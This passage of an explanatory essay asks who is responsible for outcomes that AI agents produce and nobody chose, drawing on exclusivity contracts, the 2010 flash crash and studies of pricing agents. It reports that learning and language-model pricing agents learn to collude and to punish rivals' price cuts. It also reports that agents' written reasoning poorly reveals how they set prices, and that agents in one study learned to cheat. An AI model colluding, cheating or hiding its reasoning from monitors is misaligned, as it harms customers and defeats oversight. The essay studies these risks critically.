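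When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues ask whether the agenda was adequate to the person's role, not whether she foresaw the particular act, since she delegated so that she wouldn't have to. If her limits were reasonable and she inspected the results properly, she still has to account for what happened but isn't to blame. If she left out something that a careful person in her job would have included, or skipped the inspections, she may well be to blame. If she had forbidden exclusivity and the agent agreed to it anyway, the provider must answer for a system that failed to enforce her limits. An arbitrator with good records could tell these cases apart by comparing the agenda with the contract, without knowing why the agent accepted.

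The first of these verdicts, that she must answer even when she did everything right, relies on Kiener's idea of strict answerability. David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm if they had no opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that people had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type, and that writing and revising an agenda is a way of doing so. This reply is convincing for a manager who writes her own agenda, but less so for one whose employer hands her a fixed prompt and forbids her to change it, because she had no earlier opportunity either. On this account, whoever wrote the prompt would then have to answer for the harm.

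Inspection could become as empty as approval. A firm could file an impressive agenda and hold weekly meetings about it without changing anything. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their proposal can't prevent it, though they think it makes the pretence easier to spot. They also admit that inspection is demanding, and that a person without enough time and suitable tools will fail at it. If a high-risk system can't be made open to this kind of inspection, they would postpone its use rather than relax the requirements.

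Their account covers one human principal supervising one or more agents. They say it does not yet extend to agents that negotiate jointly or to institutional principals, and the supply contract involves both. Setting limits carries over fairly easily, since neither firm needs the other's permission to restrict its own agent. Inspection carries over less well. The purchasing manager could discover that her agent keeps conceding exclusivity, but she couldn't see whether the suppliers had prompted their agents to press for it.

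An agenda makes her answerable for the contracts, but she doesn't choose their terms. A presumption against unlisted terms, of the kind that Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe, would leave a few of the contracts for her to decide, and the workload could be manageable. Suppose software compares each of the day's 500 contracts with the approved list and finds an unlisted term in 25. At 12 minutes each, she can read them in five hours.

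## Outcomes of many deals that no one chose

A manager who reads 25 contracts a day can decide sensibly on each one without knowing their combined effect on her industry. Suppose that 100 manufacturers buy the component in the invented contract. Ten established suppliers each offer nine different manufacturers a dollar or two off the price in return for exclusivity, and all of them accept. A new supplier needs 20 customers to pay for a factory, but only ten manufacturers are free to buy from it, so it never enters the market. Two years later, without new competition, the established suppliers are charging $65.

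Nobody decided to keep the newcomer out, even if someone at every firm read and approved the exclusivity clause in each of the 90 contracts. No single supplier could have let the newcomer in either, because giving up exclusivity would have freed only nine more customers, one too few.

The purchasing manager could have considered whether to accept exclusivity, but she didn't. Neither she nor any other manager at these firms was in a position to decide whether the industry should have room for another supplier.

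If governments used AI agents to negotiate defence pacts, each pact might make its two signatories safer, but together the pacts might divide a region into armed blocs that no government wanted.

### Human action without human design

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Two centuries later the economist Friedrich Hayek adapted the phrase for the title of an essay. One of Hayek's examples was a footpath across rough country. Each walker looks for the easiest way and finds it a little easier to follow where others have walked, and eventually a path forms that nobody planned.

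Hayek mostly used the idea to defend unplanned results, because markets draw on knowledge that no planner could collect. But unplanned results can also be bad, as when drivers who each take the quickest route home cause a traffic jam. Ferguson's phrase describes how an outcome came about, not whether it is good.

The "human action" half of the phrase fits less well when AI agents make the deals. Hayek's walkers chose their own steps, whereas the purchasing manager chose only a limit and a piece of software. Very little human action can be enough to produce an outcome no one chose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011. One program priced the book slightly below the other seller's copy, and the other priced it about 27% above the first, so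 each round of updates raised both prices by roughly a quarter. The sellers had chosen only their formulas, not the $24 million price, although anyone who had seen both formulas could have worked out that the prices would keep rising.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The textbook sellers wrote their pricing formulas themselves. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that find their own pricing rules by trial and error. It simulated two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm set its most profitable price given the other's current price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.9.

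The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so it could find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every price in every situation it kept an estimate, Q, of the profit that would follow in the long run. After each period it corrected the estimate it had just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

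Here α determines how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, normally 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across a wide range of settings, the programs reached 70% to 90%. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

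High prices might only mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing chances to undercut each other. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. From a shared starting price of 1.78, the other program typically cut its own price by 13% in the next period, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. This response made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Profits stayed close to the competitive level when the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not respond to a cut, or gave little weight to future profit. The high prices therefore depended on the programs punishing price cuts, which they had learned to do without a programmer writing that rule.

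In a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 periods to finish learning, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices once an hour. But they started raising prices much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first.

Some evidence also comes from a real market, German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report research that found margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. They consider this strong evidence that the software had learned to collude. The finding is at least suggestive, though margins alone aren't enough to show how the software arrived at its prices.

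Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice to reach high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on these models reached high prices without instructions to collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tests a harsher market, in which two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. Even the smallest undercut wins the whole market, so prices should fall almost to cost. With conventional learning programs, they did in 25 of 28 pairings.

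Whether language-model agents kept prices high depended on the set-up. Agents that chose one price each period and saw all past prices, including their rival's, kept prices high. Other agents worked from a summary of their own past profits and, every 25 periods, produced a set of probabilities from which software drew the prices. When two of these agents competed, prices fell towards cost. In some markets with one agent of each type, one agent posted a high price and the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, which could keep both prices well above cost.

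The 25-period version saves money because asking a model for every price is expensive. An engineer who only wants to cut computing costs may therefore determine whether customers pay a competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the prompts and the model would miss this.

Reading the agents' private reasoning might not help much either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's written reasoning accurately stated its intention to cooperate but was otherwise a poor guide to how it set prices. The model whose reasoning had the most accurate structure also kept prices above the competitive level.

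These experiments may overstate the danger, because most of them use identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient agent has more to gain from cutting its price right away. Unless they all rent the same software, real sellers differ in many such ways.

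A customer who overpays in a market like this will struggle to find anyone who chose the price level. The managers asked their programs for profit, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, which they never made. Still, either of two sellers could have ended the high prices by ordering its program to charge less, whereas no single supplier could have done as much for the excluded newcomer. A manager in 2015 could plausibly have said she didn't know software might do this, but that excuse is much weaker for one who leaves her program running today and never checks her margins.

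### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

High prices can last for years, but the 2010 flash crash, the best-known outcome that no one chose in an automated market, was over in about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of the official report on the crash by staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

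Bad news about European debt had unsettled the markets all day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The group used a program that aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the group had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

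High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45 the price fell by about 3%. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. There were hardly any real buyers left, but a program that measured only volume could not detect this. The price dropped another 1.7%.

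At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. But by then many firms' systems for trading individual shares had shut themselves down, and some orders were filled at absurd prices, such as a penny or $100,000 a share. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

Rooney (2010), in the news report *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, wrote that the fund's program had set off the crash. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded instead in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". The official account partly supports both views, since it begins with the fund's sale but attributes the collapse to the way many automated programs interacted in a market already under stress. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that the high-frequency programs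 did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

One trader did break the law. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with trying to move prices, on that day and others, by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Somebody at the fund chose to sell that afternoon, and chose a program that ignored the price. But a crash meant selling at worse prices, so it is hard to believe anyone there wanted one. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, counts 15,422 traders in E-Minis that day, and nobody has shown that any of them intended what happened to the whole market.

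People were able, however, to stop the crash and undo part of it. They had decided in advance that trading should pause under certain conditions, and CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back. CME has an interest in believing this, but the timing is good evidence, and the regulators' staff also thought that pauses can work. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades that had been made at absurd prices.

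### Why some researchers expect worse

Some researchers count the 2010 crash as an early example of a large-scale risk from AI, although the trading programs involved were far simpler than a language model and the market recovered. They do so because they expect future agents to be faster, more numerous and more alike, with fewer people able to intervene.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine personal assistants that bargain with one another ever faster, which they call high-frequency negotiation. They fear that a crash among such agents could spread to the rest of the economy. An agent that can make a thousand offers while a person reads one has an advantage, so firms will be under pressure to remove people from the process. Any safeguard then has to be in place before negotiations begin, as the exchange's pause was.

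Software is also easy to copy, so there may soon be many agents, and problems can spread quickly among them. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single doctored image infected a network of up to a million agents through their ordinary messages. The number of rounds needed grew only logarithmically with the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubles in each round, a network a thousand times larger needs about ten more rounds.

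Many of these agents will probably run on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers use AI agents to buy a component, and each day each agent has a 1% chance of misreading the news as a sign of scarcity and ordering a year's stock. If the errors are independent, about ten firms over-order each day, and rarely more than 20. If all the agents are copies of one model reading the same news, they might all make the mistake together, on one day in a hundred. The average number of errors is the same, but when all the firms over-order at once, they cause a real shortage. Actual agents would fall between these extremes, since they have different instructions.

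Making agents more varied should make collusion and simultaneous errors less likely, but it can also stop agents from coordinating when they need to. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, and put them on a simulated road with an ambulance behind them. In 31 of 40 trials, the models blocked the ambulance because they moved to opposite sides. Models without this training blocked it in only two.

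The most far-reaching concern is that eventually nobody will be able to stop or reverse a bad result. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, human influence could shrink through many reasonable choices, without any system seizing power. A firm saves money by replacing its purchasing staff with agents, but if every firm does so, few people may be left who understand the contracts well enough to object to them.

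People will still own the firms and elect the legislators, but they can change course only if they notice what is happening in time and can stop it without unacceptable losses. The exchanges could cancel trades at the end of the day because they had central records and common rules. Nobody could do the same for thousands of private supply contracts after factories had closed because of them.

Much of this is still a forecast, including a crash that negotiating agents cause in the real economy, its spread to other markets and a lasting loss of human influence. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that most of the risks they describe had not yet emerged. So far, simple programs have helped to crash a market and have probably raised the price of petrol, and language models have kept prices high in simulations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents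 built on today's models worked together on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating spread abruptly through the group, and other agents then tried to counter it.

### Whether the rule-makers are responsible

If no trader chose the crash, perhaps responsibility falls on the people who set the market's rules or could have changed them. The events of 2010 support this fairly well. Schapiro (2010), then the head of the SEC, told the Senate two weeks after the crash that the regulator and the exchanges were working on a new trading pause for individual shares. By 10 June the SEC had approved a rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Since the regulator and the exchanges agreed on this rule within five weeks of the crash, they could probably have agreed on it beforehand, though it is less clear that they should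 have seen the need for it.

Online marketplaces have similar power over prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that Amazon lets sellers look up any product's current and past prices with a simple query. Programs need this kind of information to detect and respond to a rival's price cut, and Amazon could stop supplying it. That might not be enough to lower prices, because Bichler and colleagues found that prices could stay high even when one of two agents couldn't see its rival's prices. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale may also have little incentive to bring prices down.

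Rules can also have results that their makers didn't expect. Certain firms had a duty to quote prices for buying and selling at all times, so that sellers could always find a buyer. Firms that wanted to stop trading met this duty by offering to buy at a penny, which led to the penny trades. The people who wrote the rule may have to answer for those trades, but they didn't choose them.

A more serious objection is that nobody may have had the power to change the rules. According to Tomašev and colleagues, how closely an economy of AI agents is connected to the human one will depend on human choices but "is not under the control of any single actor". A firm that slows its agents down will lose deals to firms that don't, and a country that restricts agents may lose the firms that use them. Each can truthfully say it could not have changed the outcome alone.

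The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organise. If several passengers on a train could together stop an attack that none could stop alone, they can't excuse their failure to act by saying they weren't a team. The same reasoning could apply to exchanges, AI companies or governments, but they would find it harder than the passengers to meet its conditions, because they would have to know what rule was needed and have some reason to expect the others to cooperate. Until then, each probably has a duty only to press for an agreement, which it could fulfil without getting one.

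So the claim about rule-makers is convincing for an exchange or a marketplace, where one body can change the rules, but much weaker for an open economy of agents. The market for components is somewhere in between. A competition authority can often forbid exclusive contracts that shut out newcomers, but it could hardly be blamed for missing them, because the contracts are private and a supplier they kept from opening may never complain. It could, however, require firms to report how many of their contracts are exclusive. If it then learned that 90 of the 100 manufacturers could not buy from anyone new, and chose to do nothing, it would have decided to leave the newcomer shut out.
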